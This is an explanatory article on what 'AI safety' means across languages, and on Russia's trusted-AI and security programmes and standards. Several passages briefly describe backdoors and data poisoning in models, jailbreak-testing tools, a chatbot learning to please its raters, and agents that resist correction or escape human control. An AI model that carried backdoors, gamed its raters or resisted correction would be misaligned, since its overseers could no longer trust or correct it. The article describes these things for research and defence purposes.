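# How AI Safety Is Understood and Funded in Russia and Other Non-English-Speaking Research Communities

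## What "AI safety" means and how the term is translated

AI safety is work to prevent harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Governments, companies and universities in many countries fund research under that name or a translation of it, but they don't all have the same harms in mind. A Moscow laboratory that protects image-recognition software against tampering, a German supplier that certifies braking systems and a Beijing group that tests whether a chatbot would resist shutdown can all correctly say, in their own languages, that they work on AI safety. Estimates of the number of safety researchers in non-English-speaking communities, and of their funding, therefore depend on which harms are included.

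The English term covers at least four:

- Accidents and faults: the system does damage that nobody intended, because of a bug, thin training data or conditions its designers did not foresee.
- Attacks on a model: somebody tampers with the system itself, for instance by corrupting its training data, stealing it or feeding it a doctored input.
- Misuse by people: the system does what its user asks, and the user is asking for help with fraud, a cyberattack or a weapon.
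- Loss of control: people can no longer correct or stop the system.

Engineers in older fields distinguish safety, which deals with unintended harm, from security, which deals with intentional harm. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) illustrates the difference with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may garble the message, so Alice attaches a checksum (a short number computed from the message), which Bob recomputes on arrival to detect errors. The checksum doesn't protect against Eve, who alters the message on purpose and computes a new checksum to match. Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key to detect Eve's changes.

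Accidents then fall under safety and attacks on a model under security, but the other two harms are harder to classify. A fraudster who uses a chatbot is an adversary but may not have attacked the chatbot. Loss of control counts as safety because it can happen without an outside adversary, although a system that evades correction looks a lot like an adversary to the people trying to correct it.

Lin and colleagues would like everyone to keep to the division, but English usage doesn't follow it. The field took shape from the mid-2000s among people who worried about hypothetical machines that would match or exceed human ability, and later writers used its name more broadly. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of evidence for policymakers, sorts the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as effects on jobs. It classes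 loss of control as a malfunction, alongside ordinary unreliability, and has no separate risk category for attacks on models.

Academic papers on AI safety deal with more mundane problems. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and found eight types of risk. The most common was noise and outliers in data, an ordinary engineering concern. The least common was undesirable behaviour, which includes work on whether an AI agent would accept correction. The review's method probably skews the result somewhat, because it searched for "robust" as well as "safe" and "align", which brings in many statistics papers, and left out the online forums where much of the writing on loss of control appears.

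### Three technical terms

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and training pushes the first model towards answers that the second model scores highly. This method can fail because the first model may learn to please the raters instead of doing what they wanted.

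An adversarial attack is a small, deliberate change to an input that makes a model give a wrong answer. With a photograph, the attacker works out which pixels most affect the model's output and shifts each by an amount no person would notice. Attackers can also tamper with the training data. A few doctored examples can create a backdoor, which leaves the model performing well on ordinary tests and failing only when an input contains a trigger the attacker chose.

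A foundation model is a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The language models behind chatbots are the most familiar examples. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Products built on a foundation model can inherit its flaws and backdoors, so people who work on quite different harms may be concerned with the same model.

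### One word for safety and security

Russian безопасность (*bezopasnost*), Chinese 安全 (*anquan*) and German *Sicherheit* each mean both safety and security. Engineers add qualifiers to distinguish the two. Functional safety, which means keeping a machine's faults from hurting people, is функциональная безопасность, 功能安全 or *funktionale Sicherheit*. Information security, the protection of data and computers against attackers, is информационная безопасность, 信息安全 or *Informationssicherheit*. When the qualifier is "AI", the term can again mean either safety or security.

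*Not All Anquan Is the Same* (Zhao, 2026), an appeal from Wuhan University to Chinese engineers, starts with a British example. The United Kingdom opened an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 to stress national security and crime. A Chinese translator who follows ordinary usage will use the same Chinese name for both.

Zhao also gives a hypothetical example of how the overlap could lead to harm. A carmaker claims that its self-driving system has a mitigation for every hazard on its list. If an attacker got past the signature check on remote updates and installed software that changed how the car perceives the road, the claim would no longer hold. When the paperwork calls everything an *anquan* problem, reviewers may check only whether the hazard list is complete, without asking for an analysis of possible attackers. Zhao gives no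 count of reviews that went wrong this way. Zhao proposes keeping 安全 for safety and using 安保 (*anbao*, a word for guarding people and premises) for security, but concedes that laws, standards and university courses have already established the old usage.

Translators into English have to guess. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, attaches a note to its translation of a draft Chinese standard, warning that *anquan* can be either word. The title of the final standard contains the word twice, and in CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence* it comes out once as "cybersecurity" and once as "safety". (The drafters of China's official framework do something similar in the English text of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)*, with "safety" in the title and "security" in the first principle.)

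English translations of work by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank, have used both "security" and "safety". DigiChina published excerpts from an early white paper as *Key Chinese Think Tank's "AI Security White Paper" (Excerpts)*, although the paper covered the immaturity of AI as well as malicious use. For the academy's 2025 report, the translator Jeffrey Ding used both words in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. Anyone who searches in English for "AI safety" will find the 2025 report but may miss the white paper.

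The Chinese word is even broader. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a Washington think tank, notes that it can cover extreme risks, the cybersecurity of models and the control of politically sensitive content. Nyman, who studies Chinese security politics, adds that it can also mean "stable".

French has two words for safety and security, *sûreté* and *sécurité*, but disciplines use them differently. In the nuclear industry, *sûreté* is the prevention of accidents, and *sécurité* is a broader term that includes defence against sabotage. In aviation the meanings are roughly reversed, with *sûreté* covering searches for weapons and *sécurité* covering safe flying. In computing, *sécurité informatique* is protection against attackers, while *sûreté de fonctionnement* is dependability. Japanese engineers distinguish more clearly between 安全 (*anzen*, safety) and the loanword セキュリティ (*sekyuriti*, security),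 although *anzen* also forms part of 安全保障, national security. Japan's AI safety institute avoids this ambiguity by transliterating the English word "safety" in its Japanese name.

The UN General Assembly's 2024 resolution on civilian AI, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems*, shows most of these vocabularies side by side, because UN translators had to render "safe", "secure" and "trustworthy" in French, Russian, Chinese, German and Spanish.

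| Language | Adjectives in the title | Word for word |
|---|---|---|
| English | safe, secure and trustworthy | |
| French | sûrs, sécurisés et dignes de confiance | safe, secured and worthy of trust |
| Russian | безопасных, защищенных и надежных | safe/secure, protected and reliable |
| Chinese | 安全、可靠和值得信赖 | safe/secure, reliable and worthy of trust |
| German | sicherer und vertrauenswürdiger | safe/secure and trustworthy |
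| Spanish | seguros y fiables | safe/secure and reliable |

The German and Spanish translators dropped an adjective, and the Chinese translators used "reliable" where the English has "secure". Later, the resolution encourages investment in safeguards that include "artificial intelligence systems security". The Russian version has безопасность систем искусственного интеллекта, which a translator could equally render into English as "the safety of AI systems". A research funder reading the Russian could therefore count almost any safety project as covered, although the English reads as a call for defences against attack.

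### Trusted and trustworthy

The Russian translators used the word for "reliable" to translate both "trustworthy" and, a page later, "reliable" itself. They did not use доверенный (*doverennyi*), the adjective in доверенный ИИ, "trusted AI". That word is a participle, implying that somebody has trusted the system, whereas "trustworthy" means that the system deserves trust, whether or not anyone has checked it. In Russian computing, доверенный describes a component that has passed a check, as in доверенная загрузка, "trusted boot". Trusted AI is likewise AI shown to meet set requirements for security and reliability. This leaves open who sets the requirements, a central question in the state-backed Russian programme of that name.

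Arutyun Avetisyan directs the Institute for System Programming of the Russian Academy of Sciences, which houses a research centre for trusted AI. His lecture of 30 January 2025, *Системное программирование и технологии создания доверенных систем* ("System programming and technologies for creating trusted systems"), lists efficiency, productivity and trustedness as requirements for modern software (Avetisyan, 2025). A footnote on the slide reads "Доверенность в данном контексте = безопасность" ("trustedness in this context = *bezopasnost*"). The next slides are about attackers and vulnerabilities, so "security" is the natural translation of *bezopasnost* here.

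That footnote concerns software in general. On AI, Avetisyan states in the lecture that cybersecurity is only part of trustedness and adds a "socio-humanitarian" side, with deepfake fraud and manipulation of vulnerable people as examples. The same slide includes the definition from Russia's national AI strategy, which covers far more than resistance to hackers. Under that definition, trusted technologies must meet standards of *bezopasnost*, respect principles such as non-discrimination, and exclude harm to people, society and the state.

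Even the cybersecurity half covers more than an English reader would expect. Its leading example is an accident in October 2023, when a driverless Cruise taxi in California dragged a pedestrian who had landed under its wheels. No one had attacked the car, so an English-speaking engineer would readily call this a safety failure.

The Russian public is also familiar with the idea of losing control of AI. Avetisyan also showed a December 2024 survey by the pollster VCIOM in which 38% of respondents said they did not trust AI. The reasons for distrust included faults and errors (28%), AI escaping human control (26%), use for selfish ends (23%) and data leaks (21%). These reasons are close to the four harms. Avetisyan commented that many of these fears are justified.

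### One sentence in two languages

The lecture also includes a sentence whose meaning changed in the Russian translation. It comes from a March 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The institute asked researchers to make today's systems more "accurate, safe, interpretable, transparent, robust, aligned, trustworthy, and loyal". The Russian version that Avetisyan showed has seven adjectives instead of eight. Translated back, they are accurate, safe (or secure), interpretable, understandable, reliable, consistent and trusted.

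The Russian text omits "loyal" and translates "aligned" as непротиворечивый, the word logicians use for a theory without contradictions. A graduate student who used the English sentence as a reading list would look up alignment and find work on human feedback, models that learn the wrong goal, and whether an advanced system would accept correction. A student who used the Russian sentence would look up consistency and reliability and find formal verification and software testing. "Trusted" would then lead to the kind of tools the institute builds, which detect backdoors and adversarial inputs. Even a competent reading of the Russian would give the second student no reason to suspect that a field called alignment exists.

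Other languages can express the idea. Chinese, for example, has a settled word for alignment, 对齐, and ChinAI found "value alignment lapses" (价值对齐失效) on a list of unknown risks in the state think tank's 2025 report.

Vocabulary explains only part of the disagreement over what AI safety means. Zhao says that Chinese researchers know the difference between safety and security but lack an easy way to write it. English speakers blur the two despite having a word for each. Even a perfect translation can leave a political disagreement unresolved. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Communist Party's goals shape what the Chinese state counts as safe AI, and that some of what it counts as safe is unsafe by the standards of freer societies. Institutions decide which harms get staff and money, and an ambiguous word mostly makes those choices harder for outsiders to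 see.

### Who counts as non-Anglophone

A non-Anglophone research community is a group of researchers who teach, argue, apply for grants and answer to officials mainly in a language other than English, within institutions that operate in that language. Membership depends on working language rather than nationality, so a Russian engineer at a London company is outside the Russian community, and an Indian laboratory that works in English doesn't count as non-Anglophone.

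Language of publication doesn't identify a community either, since many members publish in English. Zhao wrote for Chinese engineers and put the Chinese text first, then added a complete English version for indexing and foreign readers. Avetisyan credits the Moscow centre with more than 70 papers by 2024 in top-ranked venues, where English dominates. A reader may therefore find a community's papers in English but the reasons for its funding only in Russian or Chinese.

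"AI safety" has five meanings in these communities. State-backed laboratories in Russia mostly mean trusted software that withstands attack. Russian officials also mean models that stay under national control and respect national values. The Chinese authorities run safety and security as one programme, which covers everything from technical faults to political content. Engineers and regulators in France, Germany, Japan and South Korea tend to start from the requirement that products must not fail or injure anyone. Smaller groups in several countries mean keeping advanced AI under human control, as the founders of the English-language field did.

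## Safety as trusted, attack-resistant software in Russia

Most Russian researchers who work on trusted AI come from software security or cryptography, and they regard an AI system as software with some unusual parts. They think people should trust an AI system for the same reason they trust a bank's payment software, which is that somebody has checked it with suitable tools. They are concerned mainly with attacks on a model, followed by accidents and faults.

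The Institute for System Programming (ISP RAS), which Avetisyan directs, has done the most to develop this view. Two state bodies take a similar approach: the Academy of Cryptography, which is a scientific body, and the Federal Service for Technical and Export Control (FSTEC), which sets the rules for protecting information in state systems.

### From software bugs to trusted AI

ISP RAS has worked on tools for finding vulnerabilities in programs since 2002. In a 2024 article, Avetisyan gives the example of Heartbleed, a bug in the encryption library OpenSSL. A March 2012 release contained a mistake that let outsiders read parts of a server's memory, including unencrypted passwords. Nobody found it for two years, and by then half a million websites were vulnerable. Firewalls and antivirus programs don't remove such a flaw, because it is in the software they protect.

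Avetisyan adds that such mistakes are very hard to distinguish from planted backdoors. This probably helps explain why his colleagues feel little need to separate safety from security, since an analyst often can't tell whether a flaw is accidental and has to fix it either way.

Over the past 25 years, governments and companies have written rules for developing ordinary software securely. Microsoft published its procedure in 2004, and Russia adopted a state standard (a GOST) in 2016. ISP RAS wants to write similar rules for AI, but its existing tools examine executable code, and most of what a trained model has learned is in its parameters, which are a very large set of numbers. Ordinary tools can check the program that runs the model, but they can't find a backdoor in the model itself.

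In 2020 Russia's standards body approved a first document on the subject, GOST R 59276-2020, whose title translates as "Artificial intelligence systems. Ways of ensuring trust. General provisions". In 2021 the government held a competition for AI research centres, and ISP RAS won one of the six places with a programme on trusted AI. Its partners included the antivirus company Kaspersky, Moscow State University and Skoltech, a technical university near Moscow.

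On 23 November 2021 the Presidium of the Russian Academy of Sciences, the Academy's governing board, adopted a formal resolution on the concept. In *Искусственный интеллект в контексте информационной безопасности* ("Artificial intelligence in the context of information security"), the Presidium (2021) wrote that AI adds new types of errors and vulnerabilities to the classic ones. It called for research on the mathematics of AI security and for the use of cryptography. The speakers that day included Avetisyan, a Kaspersky director, a philosopher, and Alexander Shoitov, who was a deputy minister of digital development and president of the Academy of Cryptography.

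In a passage on ethics that goes well beyond information security, the Presidium warned that uncontrolled development could threaten humanity. It was no accident, the members wrote, that people had introduced the terms "дружественный (friendly)" and "доверенный (trustworthy)" AI, meaning AI that is benevolent towards humans. (The English words in brackets are in the original.) "Friendly AI" is an older English term, from writers who worried about loss of control, for an advanced system whose goals remain good for people. In this passage, "trusted" means benevolent towards humans rather than having passed a check.

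The orders at the end of the resolution concern only the check and don't mention friendly AI. The Presidium told one of its scientific councils to write a method for assessing trust in AI by June 2022, and it decided to propose a standard for such assessments. It also planned to request new laboratories and grants. The proposal for a standard suggests that the members didn't think the 2020 document gave laboratories a way to measure trust.

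### What the ISP RAS centre built

Turdakov, Avetisyan and colleagues (2022), in *Trusted artificial intelligence*, described the centre's first results in *Doklady*, an Academy journal. In their account, committees write requirements for AI systems while the centre builds the tools without which nobody could apply those requirements. The programme has four parts:

- Trusted versions of machine-learning frameworks, the code libraries on which developers build models.
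- Tools against threats specific to AI, including adversarial attacks, backdoors and malicious code in models, along with tools for explaining a model's answers.
- Methods and benchmark tasks for testing whether a system meets criteria of trust.
- A cloud platform that brings the tools together.

Explaining a model's answers is on the list because, Turdakov and colleagues argue, an attacker can exploit a poor explanation, for instance by poisoning the training data. Researchers who worry about loss of control also study the inner workings of models, but they mostly hope to learn what a model's goals are.

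The centre began with PyTorch and TensorFlow, two widely used frameworks that each contain millions of lines of code. The team focused on the component that loads saved models, because developers often download trained models from untrusted sources.

Fuzzing means running a program many times on damaged or random inputs and watching for crashes and hangs. A typical fuzzer takes a valid file, changes some bytes and runs the program on the result. If the altered file triggers code that has not run before, the fuzzer keeps the file and makes more changes to it. Random changes rarely get past a check such as "continue only if these four bytes equal a certain number", since the odds are about one in four billion. The institute's tool, Sydr, therefore also uses symbolic execution. Sydr treats the input as a set of unknowns, records the conditions the program tests, and solves for an input that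 would send the program down a different branch.

Static analysis examines source code without running it. An analyser such as the institute's Svace traces the values that variables could take along different paths through the program, and flags paths where errors such as writing past the end of a block of memory might occur. It can check code that no test runs, but it also raises false alarms, so people have to review the warnings.

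Fuzzing found 7 errors in PyTorch and 1 in TensorFlow, which was apparently an endless loop. Static analysis found 13 in PyTorch and 8 in TensorFlow. The team reported the errors to the frameworks' developers, proposed fixes for some of them, and collected the fixes in trusted versions of PyTorch 1.11.0 and TensorFlow 2.8.2.

These are useful repairs to software used worldwide. Their effect on people's safety is harder to judge, because the paper gives no estimate of how many of the 29 errors an attacker could have exploited, and neither technique can rule out remaining errors. The frameworks also change constantly, so the centre had to set up a system to recheck new code and update its own versions.

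The two products are now named TrustTorch and TrustFlow. According to Padaryan (2025), in *Безопасная разработка технологий ИИ* ("Secure development of AI technologies"), a state customer had received both for trial use, and TrustTorch had passed state tests as part of a larger product. Vartan Padaryan heads a laboratory at ISP RAS, so this is the institute's report on its own work.

**Attacks on models.** Even a flawless copy of PyTorch can run a backdoored model, so the centre also works on the models themselves. Its researchers successfully carried out "white-box" attacks, in which the attacker knows everything about the model, on two kinds of model supplied by partner universities. One kind marks out regions on X-ray images, and the other estimates a person's age from gene activity.

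Avetisyan describes defending against backdoors by looking for neurons that rarely activate, since these probably encode the attacker's trigger. He also shows a system that, with extra training, can recognise a person wearing a T-shirt with an adversarial sticker that would otherwise hide them from the software.

In a 2022 article based on a report to the Presidium, Avetisyan conceded that the best-studied type of attacker in research on adversarial examples is rarely effective in practice, and he called for more realistic models of attackers. He also pointed out that most defences concern image classification, whereas real systems have to do things like locate objects in a scene.

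Turdakov and colleagues also point out that it is easy to build a model that resists every adversarial attack if it doesn't have to be accurate. For example, no attack can change the output of a model that labels every picture "cat". Their benchmarks therefore have to measure performance and resistance together.

### A certificate for image classifiers

A defence that holds against every known attack may fail against a new one. Researchers have therefore looked for certificates, mathematical guarantees that a model's answer will stay the same when the input changes in a given way. *CC-Cert* (Pautov, Tursynbek and colleagues, 2021) presents one developed at Skoltech with co-authors elsewhere in Moscow. The centre's grant partly supported the work.

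Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a probability of 0.88 of showing a dog and 0.08 of showing a wolf, its next-best guess. Rotating the photograph slightly shifts the probabilities. Let Z be the largest shift in any one of them, and let c be half the gap between dog and wolf, which is 0.40. If Z is below c, the probability of "dog" stays above 0.48 and every other probability stays below 0.48, so the answer is still "dog". The answer can change only if Z is at least c, so an upper limit on the probability of that is also an upper limit on the probability that a random rotation changes the answer.

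The limit comes from the Chernoff bound. For any positive number t, Z ≥ c holds exactly when exp(tZ) ≥ exp(tc). By Markov's inequality, the probability that a positive quantity reaches some level is at most its average divided by that level. Put together, these give

P(Z ≥ c) ≤ E[exp(tZ)] · exp(−tc)

where E stands for the average over random rotations. Take t = 20, c = 0.4 and an average E[exp(tZ)] of 1.5. Then exp(−tc) = exp(−8), or about 0.000335, and the bound is 1.5 × 0.000335, or about 0.0005. At most about one random rotation in 2,000 would change the answer.

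The exponential makes the bound strong. An average of 1.5 here means that Z itself averages at most about 0.02. Applying Markov's inequality directly to Z would give 0.02 / 0.4 = 0.05, or one rotation in 20.

Nobody knows the true average in practice, so Pautov and colleagues estimate it. They apply 200 random transformations to an image, compute the bound for 500 values of t and keep the lowest. They do this 30 times, take the highest of the 30 results and divide it by 0.9 to add a margin. They prove that the final figure has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of being too low, provided that exp(tZ) has a skewed distribution and a standard deviation about as large as its mean.

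The bound may be unreliable if that condition fails. If one rotation in 10,000 abruptly changes a model's answer and the rest have almost no effect, the 6,000 sampled rotations would miss the bad one more than half the time, and the calculated bound could then be far too low. Pautov and colleagues note that the standard method, which only counts failures, needs at least 10,000 samples to support a bound of one in 10,000. Their method needs fewer because it also uses the size of each shift, but its bound can be wrong when small shifts are a poor predictor of rare large ones.

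They tested the method on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), using 500 images in each experiment. The table shows both the share of images that the model classified correctly under every transformation on a test grid and the share that received a certificate.

| Images and transformation | Training | Correct on unaltered images | Correct across the grid | Certified at 1 in 10,000 |
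|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° | ordinary | 91.2% | 73.4% | 71.0% |
| CIFAR-10, contrast and brightness | ordinary | 91.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MNIST, rotation up to 50° | ordinary | 99.3% | 18.8% | 16.4% |
| MNIST, rotation up to 50° | on transformed images | 99.0% | 98.0% | 97.6% |

A model with 91% accuracy on ordinary photographs failed on every image when the researchers could change both contrast and brightness. But training on rotated digits nearly solved the rotation problem for MNIST.

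The certified share is usually a little below the share of images classified correctly under every transformation on the grid, as expected. But for scaling combined with brightness changes on CIFAR-10, it is slightly higher, at 10.4% against 10.2%, a difference of one image. Apparently at least one image was certified even though the model misclassified it under a transformation on the grid. This can happen because the certificate concerns random transformations, and a random draw may almost never produce the one that causes the error.

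An attacker would search for a rotation that changes the answer rather than draw one at random. If one in 2,000 does, someone who can try a few thousand will probably find it. Pautov and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out the worst case and call it an important question for later work. CC-Cert resembles the checksum in the earlier example of Alice's message, which detects noise on the line but doesn't stop Eve. So although the paper begins with adversarial attacks, its guarantee is closer to what English-speaking engineers would call safety than to security.

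The certificate also covers only one image and one chosen family of transformations at a time. It doesn't address poisoned data or stolen models. Researchers still find the method useful for its original purpose, and *Towards Compact and Robust DNNs via Compression-aware Sharpness Minimization* (2026) applies it to compressed networks.

### The Consortium and its lists of threats

In 2024 the centre's work became part of a larger organisation. ISP RAS, the Academy of Cryptography and a national centre for digital cryptography founded the Консорциум исследований безопасности технологий искусственного интеллекта (Consortium for research on the *bezopasnost* of AI technologies) with the support of the Ministry of Digital Development. Given the founders, "security" is a better translation of *bezopasnost* here than "safety".

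Padaryan lists four working groups. Positive Technologies, a security company, leads the group on legislation, and the cryptography centre leads the group on testing. Gazinformservice, another security company, is in charge of a planned register of trusted AI products, and ISP RAS handles secure development. By May 2025 the development group alone had more than 20 members, including the bank VTB, several universities and many sellers of security products. The security companies know the subject, but they would also gain customers if the state made security checks compulsory.

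A threat model lists the ways somebody could harm a system, usually arranged by stage of development and matched with countermeasures. Shoitov (2025), in *Безопасность искусственного интеллекта* ("The security of artificial intelligence"), presented two. Gazinformservice prepared a matrix for the Consortium with 61 threats and 141 available solutions, covering the development of software that uses machine learning. Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, published its own threat model with 70 threats to generative and predictive AI, from data collection to the links between a model and other applications.

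The two lists are mainly useful as a shared vocabulary, because a regulator and a supplier can at least refer to the same numbered threat. The totals don't show that Sberbank was more thorough, since the lists differ in scope and either could have split or merged entries. The label "available" also doesn't indicate how well a solution works.

The Consortium was also preparing a matrix for critical infrastructure and state information systems, and Shoitov named three regions that would try it out:

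- Novosibirsk region offered a speech-recognition system for telephone self-service.
- Sakhalin region offered a system that analyses video from various sites.
- Tatarstan offered a system that recognises farmland in photographs, and GosPrompt, a generative model.

Under the plan Shoitov presented, each region signs a contract and a confidentiality agreement, then fills in a questionnaire about its AI systems. The Consortium uses the answers to draw up a list of likely vulnerabilities and a threat model. The region then hands over the system for testing on a test range or gives the testers access to it. If they find a threat with no existing remedy, the Consortium is supposed to develop and test one before sending the region its recommendations. Shoitov gave no results, and he was a senior official describing a project that his own ministry supports.

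The Consortium had many problems to address. In *Рабочая группа №1 по подготовке предложений в нормативные правовые акты* ("Working group 1 on proposals for legislation"), Alexey Sidoryuk of Positive Technologies noted that developers were using unchecked open-source models on a mass scale. He also noted a lack of standards and checking mechanisms for AI in critical infrastructure and state systems.

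The development group's own toolkit was incomplete too. In May 2025 Padaryan listed the checks that a secure development process should include and named a tool for each. The group used Garak and JailbreakBench to test whether malicious prompts could manipulate a language model, and Microsoft's Presidio to find confidential data. It was temporarily using RobustBench to test resistance to adversarial attacks while ISP RAS worked on a replacement. All of these are open-source tools from abroad. The group planned to replace such tools gradually with trusted versions, as it had done with PyTorch and TensorFlow.

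### From threat lists to standards

ISP RAS has also drafted a national standard for the secure development of AI software, through a technical committee on information protection that works with FSTEC. Padaryan, Sosnina and Turdakov (2026) presented the draft in Moscow's trusted-AI forum series on 13 May 2026, in *Разработка безопасного ПО, реализующего технологии ИИ* ("Development of secure software that implements AI technologies").

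It extends GOST R 56939-2024, the current standard for ordinary secure software, and applies to a model's parameters and to the software that runs the model, restricts its behaviour or connects it to databases and other programs. It also covers AI agents, which carry out tasks by using other software. Developers would have to set separate security requirements for the model, work out how someone might attack it, and carry out penetration tests, in which testers act as attackers.

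Two processes are new. Process 5.26, on datasets, requires developers to protect where they store training data, analyse the data with suitable tools, and have more than one person label the same examples so that a mistake or a planted label stands out. Process 5.27, on training, requires them to protect the training environment, use trusted frameworks, and add defences suited to the model. A company that followed both would have a record of where its data came from and what it did to the model, which investigators would need if a backdoor were found later.

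The draft had already been trialled at one developer organisation, and Padaryan and his co-authors described adoption in 2026 as an "optimistic" plan. No public notice of adoption had appeared by early December 2026, so it is best treated as still a draft.

Other Russian standards on AI are based on international ones. *ГОСТ Р 70462.1-2022* (2022) gives an overview of how to assess the robustness of neural networks, and *ГОСТ Р 71539-2024* (2024) sets out the life cycle of an AI system. *ПНСТ 836-2023* (2023), on functional safety and AI, is only a preliminary standard and expires on 1 January 2027.

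Regulators have been adding AI to their existing rules on information security. FSTEC updated its requirements for protecting personal data in July 2026, and the technology news site CNews (2026) reported that they would cover the use of AI. The Bank of Russia has written information security recommendations for financial companies that develop or use AI.

The Consortium also contributed to a broader draft concept of trust in AI systems, which a government working group completed in late October 2026. According to Antipov (2026), in *Доверяй, но взламывай. IT-компании предложили проверять безопасность ИИ на специальных полигонах* ("Trust, but hack: IT companies propose checking AI security on special test ranges"), Consortium members made up more than half of the group. Under the draft, independent laboratories would recreate a system's working conditions on a test range, simulate threats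 and report their findings. A system that performed its tasks and met the security requirements could then receive "trusted" status. Foreign systems could also qualify, which distinguishes this status from the categories of national and sovereign model in Russia's 2026 AI law.

The ministry told reporters that the concept is advisory and creates no compulsory tests. The foundation that administers the Consortium added that a favourable report confirms a system's properties only within the tests the laboratory ran. The newspaper Vedomosti (2026) reported that a system's owner would remain responsible for its failures even after a laboratory had confirmed that it was safe. "Trusted" in this sense is a fairly modest claim, and buyers who take it for a general guarantee will be mistaken.

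### Checkable requirements and wrong goals

Padaryan, Sosnina and Turdakov give a practical reason for starting with checkable requirements. They argue that people already ignore proposals for self-regulation and draft laws that have no clear criteria or testing tools, so rules for trusted systems should match what the technology can do. Russia's AI ethics code had 850 signatories by early 2025, but a hospital considering a piece of software would learn more about it from a report of tests and their results than from a signature on the code.

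The record with ordinary software supports them to some extent. Avetisyan describes a sister project in which more than 50 companies and universities examine Linux and related programs, whose international developers have accepted about 300 of the project's fixes. This work accumulates, and its value doesn't depend on any theory of AI. People who worry mainly about loss of control need much of it too, because nobody can claim to control a model that an outsider can alter.

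The drawback is that existing tools determine which harms receive attention. For example, the centre's roadmap shows that by May 2026 its platform could test models that classify images, tables and video, while testing for text classification was still planned. The institute assessed language models separately, partly with SLAVA, a benchmark on history and politics that fits the Russian conception of safety as national values. Meanwhile, companies were already connecting language models to other software as agents.

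A more basic objection is that a system can resist every attack and still pursue the wrong goal. For example, a chatbot might learn to please its raters, the weakness of human feedback mentioned earlier. Its developers might have used TrustTorch, found no poisoned data and protected the model from theft, and the chatbot might ignore every malicious prompt. It would still pass all these checks, because the fault would come from what the training rewarded rather than from an attacker.

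One of Avetisyan's examples has the same structure. Amazon built a model to select candidates for programming jobs and trained it on ten years of applications, most of them from men. The model then favoured men. He attributes this to vulnerabilities in AI, but nobody had tampered with the model or its data. The centre has tools for detecting bias that would probably catch this case, but they work when somebody already suspects what the model might have learned.

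Avetisyan and his colleagues don't address the objection in this form, but their work contains parts of a reply. In 2024 Avetisyan wrote that today's AI is a complex technology without agency (субъектность), and that "strong AI", with human-level abilities, exists only in theory and is probably very far off. If that is right, it makes little sense to ask what an AI system wants. But the Amazon model did its damage without anything like human-level ability. AI systems have also come closer to acting on their own since 2024, and the draft concept of October 2026 places special emphasis on agents that perform tasks independently.

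Shoitov's slides contain a similar judgement. His list of fears includes AI that "evolves" and changes its algorithms without outside control. A separate list of concrete risks includes loss of control over critical infrastructure.

Padaryan argues, more practically, that AI must not make final decisions on which life and health depend. This rule would limit the damage whether the AI has a wrong goal or has been attacked. But it works only if the person in charge notices that something is wrong, and Padaryan himself lists excessive trust in AI as one reason its users do worse work.

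The draft concept's proposed tests for agents probably come closest to meeting the objection. According to Antipov, laboratories would check an agent's access rights, its resistance to attempts to change its instructions, and whether people can undo its actions. Limiting access and being able to undo actions help whatever the cause of the problem. For example, an agent without permission to delete patient records can't delete them, whether a hacker has told it to or its own goal was badly chosen.

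Testing resistance to changed instructions is more awkward, because testers would have to make sure that the agent still accepts corrections from its legitimate operators. Otherwise, they might reward a system for being hard to correct. Antipov links the tests mainly to malicious instructions from outsiders. The same test ranges could run an agent for weeks on ordinary work, with no attacker present, and record what it does when a shortcut would serve its assigned goal better than the behaviour its owner wanted.

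## Safety as sovereignty and national values in Russia

Russian officials may consider an AI model unsafe even if it passes every security test. They worry that a foreign company or government could withdraw it, and that its answers could undermine the country's values. President Vladimir Putin raised both worries at a Moscow AI conference in November 2023. He complained that Western models were biased and sometimes ignored Russian culture, and he called the dominance of such foreign products in Russia unacceptable and dangerous. He also announced a new version of the national AI strategy.

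### The strategy in 2019 and 2024

Putin had approved the first version of the strategy, which runs to 2030, by Decree 490 of 10 October 2019. Paragraph 19 lists principles that everyone carrying out the strategy must follow. One is *bezopasnost*, defined as a ban on using AI to harm people or companies deliberately, plus a duty to prevent and reduce the risk of bad consequences, so it covers both misuse and accidents. Technological sovereignty is a separate principle that calls for national self-reliance in AI, partly through a preference for domestic products. Under this wording, being foreign did not in itself make a model unsafe.

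Readers of English sources could easily miss the sovereignty principle. Kaspersky's *AI regulation in Russia* (2024) lists some of the principles in paragraph 19, including human rights, transparency, safety and security, but leaves out sovereignty.

The 2019 strategy also discusses "universal (strong)" AI, which could solve varied tasks and adapt to new conditions as a person does. It calls creating such AI a hard scientific problem whose solution could have negative consequences as well as benefits. It attributes those negative consequences to the social and technological changes that accompany AI, not to a system that people can't correct.

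Decree 124 of 15 February 2024 revised the 2019 strategy and added definitions of large foundation models, strong AI and trusted AI technologies. The definition of trusted technologies, which Avetisyan showed in his lecture, requires that they do no harm to society or the state. An official might argue that a chatbot's account of a war does such harm. The definition of strong AI describes what such a system could do, without treating it as a hazard.

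### The ethics code of 2021

Large companies and state bodies signed an AI ethics code in October 2021, between the two versions of the strategy. Kaspersky describes it as a set of recommendations that developers and users are not required to follow. A commission oversees the code, assesses risks and effects on society, and collects examples of good practice.

One recommendation in the code comes close to the concern with loss of control. Under a heading on recursive self-improvement (AI that makes itself more capable, then uses the gain to improve itself again), the code encourages developers to cooperate in identifying ways to create strong AI and prevent the threats it could bring, and says the use of strong AI should be under state control. It does not explain how the state could correct such a system, which people who worry about loss of control would want to know.

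### How a regulatory bill became a support bill

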